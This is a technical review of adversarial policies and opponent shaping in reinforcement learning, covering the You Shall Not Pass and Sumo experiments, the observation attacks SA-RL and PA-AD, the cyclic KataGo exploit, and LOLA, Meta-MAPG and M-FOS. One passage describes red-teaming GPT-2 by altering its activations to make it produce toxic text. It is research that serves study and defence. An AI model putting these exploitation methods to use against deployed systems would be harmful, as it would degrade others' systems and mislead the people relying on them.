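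A further test by Gleave and colleagues showed that seeing the adversary caused the runner's falls. They "masked" the runner by replacing its observation of the opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting position. The table shows how often the opponent won.

| Opponent in You Shall Not Pass | Win rate against normal runner | Win rate against masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
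| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The masked runner did worse against an ordinary blocker, as expected, but almost always beat the adversary. Free information never lowers an ideal Bayesian agent's expected performance, but the trained runner had learned to use information about its opponent in a way the adversary could exploit.

Gleave and colleagues also examined the victim's activations, the numbers that a network's internal units produce as it processes an input. They fitted a statistical model to the victim's activations in games against an ordinary opponent, then used it to measure how probable the victim's activations were against other opponents. Activations against the adversary were the least probable, but those against the random opponent were only slightly more probable, even though the random opponent hardly ever won outside Kick and Defend. Unusual activations therefore do not fully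 explain why the victim lost to the adversary.

The poor results in Sumo Ants led Gleave and colleagues to suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of what it observes. A humanoid's joint positions take 24 numbers to describe, and an ant's take 15. The comparison supports their hypothesis but can't settle it, because a four-legged robot may also be harder to topple.

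Finally, Gleave and colleagues fine-tuned the runner against its adversary. The adversary's win rate dropped to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against an ordinary blocker. A second version trained against both opponents and kept more of its skill, although the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, about ten percentage points more than before. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against both versions. These won at least as often as the first adversary had, and they also beat the original runner. They lay flat and tripped the runner as it passed, whereas the first adversary had won without contact. Gleave and colleagues had some hope that more fine-tuning would help, because the simplest way of confusing the runner no longer worked.

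### When one side's gain is not the other's loss

An adversary that maximises its own reward harms the victim reliably only if the game is zero-sum. Many games are not, because their designers give both players the same reward for a draw or add small rewards for progress. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, therefore trained the adversary to maximise the difference between its own expected return and the victim's, $V^\alpha-V^\nu$. Bui and colleagues show that the gradient of this objective is

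$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_k\gamma^k\big(r^\alpha_k-r^\nu_k\big)\right)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi^\alpha_\theta(a^\alpha_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

In a zero-sum game $r^\nu=-r^\alpha$, so the difference between the adversary's reward and the victim's is twice the adversary's reward, and the objective is equivalent to Gleave's. In other games the attacker needs to know the victim's rewards. Guo and colleagues consider this realistic, since players can often see who won or how many units each side has lost. Their algorithm estimates a separate advantage for each player and applies PPO's clipping rule to both.

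The change made the biggest difference in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. Guo's adversary won 98% of games, compared with 31% for one trained by Gleave's method. The game's intermediate rewards let an adversary raise its own score with little effect on its opponent's.

In Sumo Ants, Guo's adversary won or drew about 88% of games, mostly by jumping to the ground. In Guo's experiments, a player who falls before any contact gets a draw. Gleave and colleagues had removed that rule and also penalised draws as heavily as losses. When the objective is the difference between the two rewards, a draw that gives both players the same reward counts as zero, which is better than losing. Much of this adversary's success therefore comes from the rules and the reward rather than from any weakness in the victim's network.

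Guo and colleagues repeated the masking test by zeroing out their victims' observations of the adversary. In You Shall Not Pass, the share of games the victim won or drew rose from 26% to 98%, which matches Gleave's finding. In StarCraft II, it rose only from 2% to 24%. The same masked StarCraft victim avoided defeat in 98% of games against an adversary trained by Gleave's method, so masking had not made it helpless. Guo's StarCraft adversary still won about three-quarters of its games when the victim couldn't see it, so confusing the victim can't be the main reason it wins.

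Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept to zero-sum games but extended PPO and guided the adversary with an explainable-AI technique, which identifies the inputs that drive a network's output. These adversaries exploited their victims more effectively than earlier ones, and their training varied less from run to run.

### Predicting the victim or reading its network

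Bui and colleagues thought an adversary that learns only from the games it has played might do badly in unfamiliar situations. They added an imitator, a network that learns to copy the victim from records of the victim's play. At each step, the imitator predicts the victim's next action, and the adversary receives this prediction as an extra input. The imitator trains against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the victim's. In an enhanced version, the imitator is also rewarded for reducing the adversary's return, which makes it a somewhat stronger opponent than the victim it copies.

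The table gives win rates over 1,000 games against Bansal's original players, as Bui and colleagues measured them.

| Game | Ordinary opponent | Gleave's method | Guo's method | With imitator | With enhanced imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% | 48% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 56% | 68% | 58% | 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% | 22% | 36% | 73% | 72% |
| Sumo Ants | 39% | 10% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

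The imitator helped most in Sumo Humans. In You Shall Not Pass, the plain imitator did worse than Guo's method, which uses no imitator, and the enhanced imitator only matched it. In Sumo Ants, both imitator versions and Guo's method mostly drew.

Gleave's method won 86% of games in You Shall Not Pass in the original work, but only 56% here and about 52% in Guo's experiments. Gleave and colleagues reported the best of five training runs, which may explain part of the gap. An attack's measured strength evidently depends a good deal on who trains it and how they choose which run to report.

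A victim with frozen weights may also change when its developers release an update. Bui and colleagues prove that if the update changes the victim's action probabilities only slightly in every state, the best return an adversary can achieve also changes only slightly. This guarantee does not extend to large changes. In the pennies game, for example, the adversary trained on a frozen copy of the learner lost every round once the live learner switched sides.

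In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) let the adversary read the victim's network. The victims played Google Research Football, in which each player controls a team of eleven. One type of adversary received the victim's action probabilities and its estimate of how well the game was going. That estimate is useful because reversing its sign approximates the adversary's prospects. A second type received the activations of the victim's final layer, and a third received both sets of information. Each trained against 20 victims.

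All three did better than a black-box adversary that saw only the game. Those with access to the activations were as strong after 5 million steps as the black-box adversary was after 50 million. Casper and colleagues also trained policies that read and altered activations in GPT-2, a small language model, to make it produce toxic text, and white-box access helped there too. They argue that such methods favour defenders, since developers can always read their own network's weights and outside attackers usually can't.

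### Learning which observations to falsify

The 2017 attacks computed each perturbation from a formula. An attacker can instead plan ahead by training a policy to choose how to falsify each observation. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) defines this setting as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. In each state $s$, an adversary $\nu$ picks a false state $\hat s$ from a set $B(s)$ of permitted ones, usually those within a small distance of $s$. The victim acts as if it were in $\hat s$, but the environment continues from $s$.

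If the victim is frozen, finding the most damaging adversary is again a single-agent problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, use this fact to train one. The adversary's action is the false state, its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed, and its transition probabilities are

$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

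In this method, which Sun and colleagues call SA-RL, a network outputs a perturbation, the algorithm trims it to the permitted size, and PPO updates the network. The attacker must be able to run the victim but doesn't need to read its weights.

Zhang and colleagues use a small grid world to show that a policy can be vulnerable even without a neural network. The victim follows an exactly optimal policy, stored as a table, for reaching a target while avoiding traps. The adversary can only misreport the victim's position as a neighbouring cell, but that is enough to make the victim walk into a trap repeatedly.

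SA-RL becomes impractical when the observations are images, because the adversary must choose a value for every pixel. PA-AD, the method that Sun and colleagues introduced, splits the work between a "director" and an "actor". The director is a learned policy that decides how the victim's behaviour should change. The actor isn't a learned policy. At each step, it uses the victim's weights to search for the false observation that best produces the requested change. If the victim always takes its most probable action, the director simply names an action $\hat a$, and the actor looks for the permitted observation that maximises

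$$\pi(\hat a\mid\tilde s)-\max_{a\ne\hat a}\pi(a\mid\tilde s)$$

A positive result means the victim will take action $\hat a$. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so choosing an action is far simpler for the director than choosing an image.

For a victim that chooses at random among its actions, the director instead picks a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far that way as the limit on perturbations allows. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one optimal attack always pushes as far as possible in some direction, so dividing the work between director and actor does not rule out the best attack. The proof assumes that the director learns perfectly and the actor's search is exact, neither of which holds in practice.

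In the Pong test described earlier, PA-AD made the victim lose by the maximum of 21 points. SA-RL, given the same number of training steps, barely affected the victim, which still won by 20. An evaluator who had used only SA-RL would have called this victim robust. PA-AD's margin over other methods was much smaller in some games. In Seaquest, it cut one victim's average score from 10,650 to 2,304, while an improved version of the myopic attack cut it to 2,337.

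Simulated robots have much smaller observations, and SA-RL does well on them. The table shows average rewards for victims trained with PPO. Robust Sarsa is an older method that learns how good each action is and steers the victim towards bad ones.

| Simulated robot | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
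| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The rewards were negative because the robots moved away from their goal, whereas Robust Sarsa mostly made them stop. PA-AD did best on Ant, whose observations contain 111 numbers, compared with 11 to 17 for the others. SA-RL was still the stronger attack on HalfCheetah, although it had no access to the victim's weights.

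### Beating a superhuman Go program

All these victims played video games or controlled simulated robots, and few people would have considered the robots experts. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, results first released in 2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues chose a much stronger victim, KataGo, the best publicly available program for the board game Go. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

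KataGo's network has one output that gives a probability for each possible move and another that estimates the chance of winning. Before it moves, the program normally explores possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search, using the network to decide which ones to examine. The number of visits measures how much it searches. Without any search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best humans.

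Programs like KataGo learn through self-play, by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead used "victim-play", in which the adversary plays against a frozen KataGo and learns only from its own turns. A self-play program's search models the opponent as choosing moves the way the program does. That would predict KataGo's moves poorly here, so the adversary's search uses KataGo's network to predict them.

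The standard version of the search takes the victim's moves straight from KataGo's network, as if KataGo did no searching. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search for each victim move it simulates, but this multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. Either way, the attacker must be able to run KataGo's network on any position but does not need to read its weights.

The adversary starts from random weights and would lose almost every game against full-strength KataGo. It therefore trains first against an early version, moves to a stronger one whenever its win rate passes a threshold, and later faces versions that search more.

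The first adversary exploited the rule that the game ends when both players pass. It secured one corner and scattered stones across KataGo's much larger area. Human players would treat those stones as dead, but under the computer rules that KataGo used, an area containing enemy stones earns nothing until its owner captures them. KataGo passed too early, the adversary passed in reply, and KataGo lost on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. KataGo had trained under these rules, although one could still call its losses a technicality.

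Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until doing so could no longer change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They retrained it against the patched version, and it found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this "cyclic" adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

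| KataGo's visits per move | Passing patch | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | on | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | on | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | off | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | off | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but at ten million visits a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last two results rest on only 50 games each, so the adversary's true win rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, which is still more than half. At the same time, Timbers and colleagues worked on a copy of another Go program, AlphaZero, and reached win rates of 90% without search and 65% at 800 visits.

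The adversary is a bad Go player that loses to human amateurs, and its skill is specific to programs with this weakness. But its strategy is simple enough for a person to learn. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

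Two other superhuman Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, share the weakness. The adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without having trained against either. Those rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than its opponent's, and people have beaten both programs by playing the cyclic strategy by hand. KataGo's developers have since added cyclic positions to its training.

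### Why self-play left the weakness in place

Self-play seems like it should prevent this, because the learner always faces an opponent of its own strength and should encounter any trick that works against it during training and learn to counter it. Idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit.

Robinson's theorem applies only to fictitious play, and only to each player's average strategy over the whole history. Real self-play programs instead improve in small steps against recent copies of themselves, and their developers release the latest network rather than an average of all the earlier ones. Gleave and colleagues add that self-play can settle at a local equilibrium, where neither player gains from a small change but a very different strategy would win. Their adversaries started from random weights, far from anything the victims had trained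 against.

A self-play program also learns mainly about positions that arise when it plays itself. Wang and colleagues expect self-play to have found and removed the easy exploits. The cyclic attack was probably hard to find because two copies of KataGo misjudge the position in the same way. If the network gives the player with the ring a 99% chance of winning, nothing leads either copy to steer the game towards capturing the ring.

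Beating one's past self guarantees general progress only if the game is transitive, meaning that a player who beats a second player also beats everyone the second player can beat. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a game that isn't transitive. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki and colleagues argued that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases, which would make cycles rare among strong players. KataGo beats human professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. This cycle includes weak players, so it doesn't directly refute a claim about expert play, but it shows that a program can beat strong opponents, including earlier versions of itself, and still lose to a weak one trained specifically to beat it.

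## Policy gradients that account for the opponent's learning, 2017–2021

When a victim is still training, an adversary's actions affect what it learns, but a policy gradient computed against a frozen victim omits this effect. From 2017 onwards, deep reinforcement learning researchers worked out how to include it in the gradient. Many of them hoped to get selfish agents to cooperate, and several of their test games are not zero-sum, but the same mathematics applies to an adversary that accounts for its victim's learning.

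### Adding the opponent's next step

Two players have policy parameters $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ and expected returns $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ and $V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$. The symbols $\nabla_1$ and $\nabla_2$ denote gradients with respect to $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$. A naive first player treats $\theta^2$ as fixed and changes $\theta^1$ by $\delta\nabla_1V^1$, where $\delta$ is its step size.

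Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a rule known as LOLA, which assumes that the opponent is about to take a naive step of its own:

$$\Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_2V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size that the first player attributes to the opponent, often called the lookahead. The first player now tries to raise $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)$, its return after the opponent's update. If the update is small, a first-order expansion gives

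$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)\approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)+(\Delta\theta^2)^{T}\nabla_2V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

The opponent computes its gradient from games against $\theta^1$, so $\Delta\theta^2$ depends on $\theta^1$. Differentiating with the product rule therefore produces three terms:

$$\nabla_1V^1+\underbrace{(\nabla_1\Delta\theta^2)^{T}\,\nabla_2V^1}_{\text{shaping}}+\underbrace{(\nabla_1\nabla_2V^1)\,\Delta\theta^2}_{\text{anticipation}}$$

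The first term is the naive gradient. In the shaping term, $\nabla_2V^1$ gives the changes to the opponent that would help the first player, and $\nabla_1\Delta\theta^2$ shows how the first player's behaviour alters the opponent's next step. Their product favours behaviour that makes this step more helpful to the first player. The anticipation term adjusts for the opponent's expected step but gives no incentive to influence it.

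LOLA keeps the shaping term and drops the anticipation term. Foerster and colleagues did this to focus on influencing the opponent, and left the effect of the missing term to later work. To compute the shaping term, the first player needs the opponent's rewards and current parameters. It must also be correct in assuming that the opponent follows its own gradient, and its estimate of the opponent's step size must be roughly correct.

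### A game with two numbers

The effect is easiest to see in a game where each player's policy is a single number. The first player chooses $x$ and earns $xy$, while the second chooses $y$ and earns $-xy$. The only equilibrium is at $x=y=0$.

Suppose both players start at 1 and use a step size of 0.1. The first player's gradient is $y=1$, so a naive update moves it to 1.1. The second player's gradient is $-x=-1$, so a naive update moves it to 0.9. Their squared distance from the equilibrium grows from 2 to 2.02. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues show in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) that this happens from every starting point except the equilibrium. With step size $\alpha$, each pair of naive updates multiplies the squared distance by $1+\alpha^2$, so the players spiral outwards forever.

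With LOLA and a lookahead of 1, the first player predicts that the opponent will change $y$ by $-x$. This predicted step falls by 1 for each unit that $x$ rises, and the first player's return rises by $x$ for each unit that $y$ rises. The shaping term is the product of these two rates, $-x$, which is $-1$ here. It exactly cancels the naive gradient, so the first player does not move.

| First player's rule | Gradient used | New values of $x$ and $y$ | Squared distance from equilibrium |
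|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 1.1, 0.9 | 2.02 |
| LOLA | 1 − 1 | 1.0, 0.9 | 1.81 |
| LOLA with the anticipation term restored | 1 − 1 − 1 | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.62 |

Raising $x$ increases the return while $y$ is positive, but it also makes the opponent cut $y$ faster. LOLA accepts a slightly lower return now (0.90 instead of 0.99) so that the opponent cuts $y$ more slowly. If both players keep updating this way, $x$ and $y$ spiral in to zero.

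The lookahead of 1 is ten times the opponent's actual step of 0.1. With a lookahead of 0.1, the shaping term shrinks to −0.1 and the players circle the equilibrium indefinitely. Restoring the anticipation term, which LOLA drops, would then make them spiral slowly inwards, so this term can determine whether play converges.

### What LOLA achieves against a naive learner

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA mainly on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting always scores higher within a round, but a player who remembers the previous round can reward cooperation. The best-known way to do so is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

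A policy in this iterated prisoner's dilemma experiment consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. With exact gradients, pairs of naive learners mostly ended up defecting and averaged −1.98 a round. Pairs of LOLA learners played in a way consistent with tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged −1.06. In repeated matching pennies, pairs of LOLA learners reached the even-odds equilibrium 98.8% of the time, while naive pairs never reached it.

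The mixed pairings matter more for an adversary. The table gives the average reward per round for the player named on the left. "Second-order LOLA" assumes that its opponent also uses LOLA.

| Player | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 | not reported |

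LOLA beats the naive learner, but the naive learner also does better than it would against another naive learner. Influencing a learner therefore need not harm it, and in this game a selfish player that can influence a learner does so partly to make the learner more cooperative. Second-order LOLA gains nothing by modelling a LOLA opponent more accurately, and it does worse than plain LOLA against a naive opponent because its model of that opponent is wrong.

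Foerster and colleagues took these results as early evidence that LOLA is hard to exploit, at least by other gradient-based methods. They expected that an adversary searching more widely could still exploit LOLA, just as LOLA had exploited naive learners.

### Keeping up with an opponent that changes

An agent can also accept that its opponent will change, and learn to adapt quickly to those changes. In *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017) trained agents to do this with a modified version of MAML, a method that learns a good starting point for policy gradient steps.

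During training, the agent plays several episodes against version $i$ of an opponent and takes a few gradient steps from its starting parameters $\phi_0$:

$$\phi_m=\phi_{m-1}+\alpha_m\nabla J_i(\phi_{m-1}),\qquad m=1,\dots,M$$

where $J_i$ is its expected return against that version. Ordinary MAML would then test the adapted policy $\phi_M$ against the same opponent. Al-Shedivat and colleagues tested it against the next version instead, and the outer loop tuned both $\phi_0$ and the step sizes $\alpha_m$ to raise $J_{i+1}(\phi_M)$. The agent thus learns to use experience of the present opponent to prepare for the one that comes next.

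In a real match the agent can't play the same opponent again from $\phi_0$, so it reuses the games it has just played with its adapted policy, giving more weight to those that the starting policy would have been more likely to produce.

The main test was RoboSumo, a wrestling game between simulated robots with several legs. A robot wins by pushing its opponent out of the ring or making the opponent's body touch the ground. Al-Shedivat and colleagues trained three opponents through self-play and saved every version. In the test matches, the agent met a later version in each round, beginning with version 700. The agent had only three episodes per round to adapt, while the opponent had trained on 90 episodes between versions.

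The meta-learned agents mostly raised their win rates within about 100 episodes. Agents that did not adapt, relied on the memory of an RL² network, or kept training with PPO often did worse as the match went on. But once a round lasted more than about 50 episodes, PPO training had enough data to become competitive. The meta-learned agents barely benefited from the extra episodes, because they always took three gradient steps from the same starting point.

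The opponents in these matches came from a recorded sequence of versions, which the agent's actions could not change. The test therefore shows that an agent can keep up with a changing opponent, but it gives little evidence about how the agent would do against one that reacts to it. A second experiment came closer to testing this, since both sides could adapt. Al-Shedivat and colleagues ran 1,000 matches of 100 rounds among 105 agents that differed in body, network and method of adaptation. The meta-learners had the highest skill ratings for each kind of body and network. When losers were removed from a population of 1,050 agents and winners were copied, most of the agents were meta-learners after ten generations.

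The method needs second derivatives, which made training about ten times slower than for the other agents. Al-Shedivat and colleagues also thought it unlikely to work when rewards are rare, and in RoboSumo they added smaller rewards for things like moving towards the opponent. Another team later found training very sensitive to the relative weights of these extra rewards and couldn't reproduce the RoboSumo results with the default settings.

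### A gradient with three parts

*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2021) combined two ideas in a method called Meta-MAPG. The method chooses a starting policy by accounting for both how the agent will learn from it and how the other player, or peer, will learn from playing against it.

Let $\phi_\ell$ and $\psi_\ell$ be the agent's and the peer's parameters after $\ell$ updates, and let $\tau_\ell$ be the games they play with those parameters. Both players update by following their own policy gradients. If $G(\tau_L)$ is the agent's return in the games after update $L$, the gradient of its expected value with respect to the starting parameters is

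$$\mathbb{E}\left[G(\tau_L)\left(\underbrace{\nabla_{\phi_0}\log\pi(\tau_0\mid\phi_0)}_{\text{current policy}}+\underbrace{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\nabla_{\phi_0}\log\pi(\tau_\ell\mid\phi_\ell)}_{\text{own learning}}+\underbrace{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\nabla_{\phi_0}\log\pi(\tau_\ell\mid\psi_\ell)}_{\text{peer learning}}\right)\right]$$

Each $\log\pi$ is the log-probability of one player's actions in those games. The training objective is the sum of the returns obtained after each update.

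The current-policy part is the usual policy gradient for the first batch of games. The own-learning part accounts for how the agent's later parameters depend on its initial parameters $\phi_0$. The peer's later parameters $\psi_\ell$ also depend on $\phi_0$, since the peer learned from games against the agent, and the peer-learning part accounts for this. Like LOLA's shaping term, it captures the agent's influence on the peer's learning, but over several updates instead of one. Without the peer-learning part, the formula reduces to the gradient that Al-Shedivat and colleagues used, which Kim and colleagues call Meta-PG.

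Kim and colleagues use the $xy$ game to show how much the peer-learning part can matter. If both players again start at 1, but with Kim and colleagues' larger step size of 0.75, one naive update each takes them to 1.75 and 0.25, and the first player earns about 0.44. Meta-PG treats the opponent's new value of 0.25 as given. Because that value is positive, Meta-PG raises the starting $x$ until it reaches 1.33, where the opponent's update brings $y$ to zero and the first player earns nothing. The full gradient lowers the starting $x$ to about 0.29, which raises the return after the update to 0.81. In the paper's experiment, which drew the opponent's starting value at random, Meta-PG also got worse as training went on, while Meta-MAPG found a winning strategy.

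### Meta-MAPG's experiments

For the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Kim and colleagues created 480 starting policies for the peer, some inclined to cooperate and some to defect, and set 40 aside for the final test. Both players then updated their policies up to seven times. They compared methods including Meta-PG, LOLA-DiCE (a version of LOLA that makes higher derivatives easier to estimate) and a plain policy gradient.

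Meta-MAPG earned the highest rewards against both kinds of peer. The other agents began by defecting, which earned high rewards in the first batch of games but soon led the peer to defect too. Meta-MAPG began by cooperating, so the peer's updates kept the peer fairly cooperative, and Meta-MAPG exploited this by defecting later. Kim and colleagues describe this as deceiving the peer, although the peer in this experiment has no explicit beliefs, only a policy updated from its recent rewards.

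Meta-MAPG's rewards after each update added up to 13.77, and Meta-PG's to 6.13. When the test peers differed markedly from those in training, Meta-MAPG's total fell to 11.12 and Meta-PG's rose to 7.60, so Meta-MAPG's advantage shrank by more than half.

In rock-paper-scissors, the other methods won the first few batches of games, and in response the opponent moved towards playing all three actions equally often. Meta-MAPG lost a little in the first two batches and won much more in the later ones. Deng and colleagues' limit on such gains in zero-sum games did not apply, because the opponent had no regret guarantee. Shaping was also harder than in the prisoner's dilemma. With three or four players, every method's returns fell, but Meta-MAPG still did better than Meta-PG.

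Removing either the own-learning part or the peer-learning part made Meta-MAPG clearly worse. An agent can't exploit the peer's learning without foreseeing it, and if it ignores its own learning, it is poorly prepared to respond once the peer has changed.

The peer-learning part made little difference in a cooperative task. Two agents controlled the front and back legs of a simulated robot that was supposed to run right, but the peer had previously learned to run left. Meta-MAPG and Meta-PG performed about equally well, and both beat LOLA-DiCE and the plain policy gradient. Since both agents received the same reward, the peer was already learning what suited its partner. This was the only one of these tests with continuous control, so Kim and colleagues' evidence that shaping works against an opponent comes entirely from small matrix games.

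### When the opponent's parameters are hidden

Meta-MAPG needs the peer's parameters during training but not afterwards. Kim and colleagues also tried a version that estimates these parameters by finding the values that make the peer's observed actions most likely. It earned less reward than the version with the true parameters but more than Meta-PG.

Foerster and colleagues had found a similar loss in the Coin Game, where a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gains one point for taking any coin but loses two when the other agent takes a coin of the first agent's colour. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour when they had access to each other's parameters, but only about 60% were when they had to estimate those parameters.

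Better estimates would not fully solve the problem, because many different sets of weights make a neural network behave the same way, so observing an opponent's actions can't identify its weights. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) gave two networks the same behaviour but different weights, and found that a single LOLA update could leave them behaving very differently. They also found that LOLA often settles on constant defection in the iterated prisoner's dilemma when neural networks replace the table of five probabilities. Their correction, POLA, penalises changes in behaviour rather than in weights, and its practical approximations learn to cooperate more reliably.

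### Step size and noise

LOLA's expansion assumes that the opponent's step is small. But the shaping term is proportional to that step, so the learner has less influence to exploit as the approximation becomes more accurate. A lookahead much larger than the opponent's real step strengthens the term, as in the $xy$ example, but it models an opponent that takes larger steps than the real one.

The shaping term is also difficult to estimate from sampled games. It requires a second derivative of the opponent's return, which Foerster and colleagues estimate with

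$$\nabla_1\nabla_2V^2=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r^2_t\left(\sum_{l\le t}\nabla_1\log\pi^1(a^1_l\mid s_l)\right)\left(\sum_{l\le t}\nabla_2\log\pi^2(a^2_l\mid s_l)\right)^{T}\right]$$

where $r^2_t$ is the opponent's reward at step $t$. The estimate is correct on average, but it multiplies two sums that both grow noisier as the game gets longer. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 games. Even so, the share of tit-for-tat play in the prisoner's dilemma was 66%, compared with 81% for exact gradients.

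An opponent is also harder to predict and steer when it learns from only a few games, because its updates are noisy. Kim and colleagues varied the number of games between updates from 4 to 64, and Meta-MAPG generally earned less reward with fewer games. It still did better than the other methods tested at every batch size.

### When both players try to shape each other

Two LOLA learners each assume that the other is naive, and both are wrong. In the prisoner's dilemma the mistake did no harm. Letcher and colleagues constructed a game in which it leaves both players worse off, even with the anticipation term restored. Two riders on a tandem face in opposite directions and push with forces $x$ and $y$. Each finds it easier to pedal forwards, but the bicycle moves smoothly only if one of them pedals backwards. Their payoffs are

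$$V^1=2x-(x+y)^2,\qquad V^2=2y-(x+y)^2$$

Naive learners can settle at any point where $x+y=1$, and their payoffs there sum to zero. LOLA learners with a step size of 0.1 settle where $x+y=4/3$ and lose 4/9 each on average. Each LOLA learner pushes harder because it expects the other to give way, but neither does. Letcher and colleagues call this "arrogant" behaviour.

Removing the shaping term gives an older method, LookAhead, which avoids this failure but mostly defects in the prisoner's dilemma. The shaping term is therefore responsible for both the cooperation in that game and the losses in the other. Letcher and colleagues' correction, stable opponent shaping, scales the term down when it opposes LookAhead's direction too strongly or when play is close to settling. This guarantees local convergence with small enough steps, and the method still produces tit-for-tat.

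Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) prove that update rules can push players away from stable resting points even when the rules predict each other correctly, so the players' wrong models of each other may not fully explain the tandem losses. Their method, COLA, trains a pair of such rules and converges for a wider range of lookaheads than LOLA. It fails to find tit-for-tat, although its total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is close to the best possible.

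All of these corrections still require knowing a great deal about the opponent. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) assumes full access to the opponent's learning algorithm, rewards and gradients, although by 2022 a method called M-FOS already allowed an agent to learn to shape its opponents without assuming anything about how they learn.

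## Meta-learned adversaries that steer a learner, 2022–2026

LOLA looks one update ahead and needs a formula for how its opponent learns. An attacker without such a formula can still train against copies of the learner, if it can run them. From 2022 onwards, researchers used meta-learning to train agents this way, to maximize their total reward over dozens of the learner's updates.

### A game whose moves are policies

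*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats steering a learner as a second game, called the meta-game, on top of the ordinary one. The table compares the two games for the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

| | Ordinary game | Meta-game |
|---|---|---|
| One step | One round | One whole episode |
| State | Both players' moves in the last round | Both players' policies in the last episode |
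| Action | Cooperate or defect | The policy to play in the next episode |
| Reward | The payoff from the round | The return from the episode |

Suppose the shaper plays policy $\phi_t$ in episode $t$ and the learner plays $\psi_t$. In the method that Lu and colleagues call M-FOS, a network with parameters $\theta$ reads both policies from the last episode and chooses the shaper's next one. A lifetime consists of $T$ episodes, and the objective is

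$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(\phi_t,\psi_t)\right],\qquad \phi_t\sim\pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid\phi_{t-1},\psi_{t-1})$$

where $R$ is the shaper's return in one episode.

In training, both players begin each lifetime with new policies and play an episode. The learner then updates by its own rule, the network outputs the shaper's next policy, and they play again. When the lifetime ends, the algorithm adjusts $\theta$ and starts another.

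Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against simulated robots by treating a frozen victim as part of the environment. M-FOS does the same with a victim that learns. The learner's update helps determine the next state of the meta-game, so the usual policy gradient applies, except that each action is the choice of a whole policy. M-FOS therefore never differentiates through the learner's update, and it doesn't require knowledge of the learner's update rule or rewards. Lu and colleagues optimised $\theta$ with PPO and with genetic algorithms, which use no gradients.

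M-FOS does use information about its opponent, however. In small matrix games, it takes the opponent's policy as input. In larger games, a policy may have thousands of weights, so the network takes records of past play instead. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that this works if the records represent the policies well enough.

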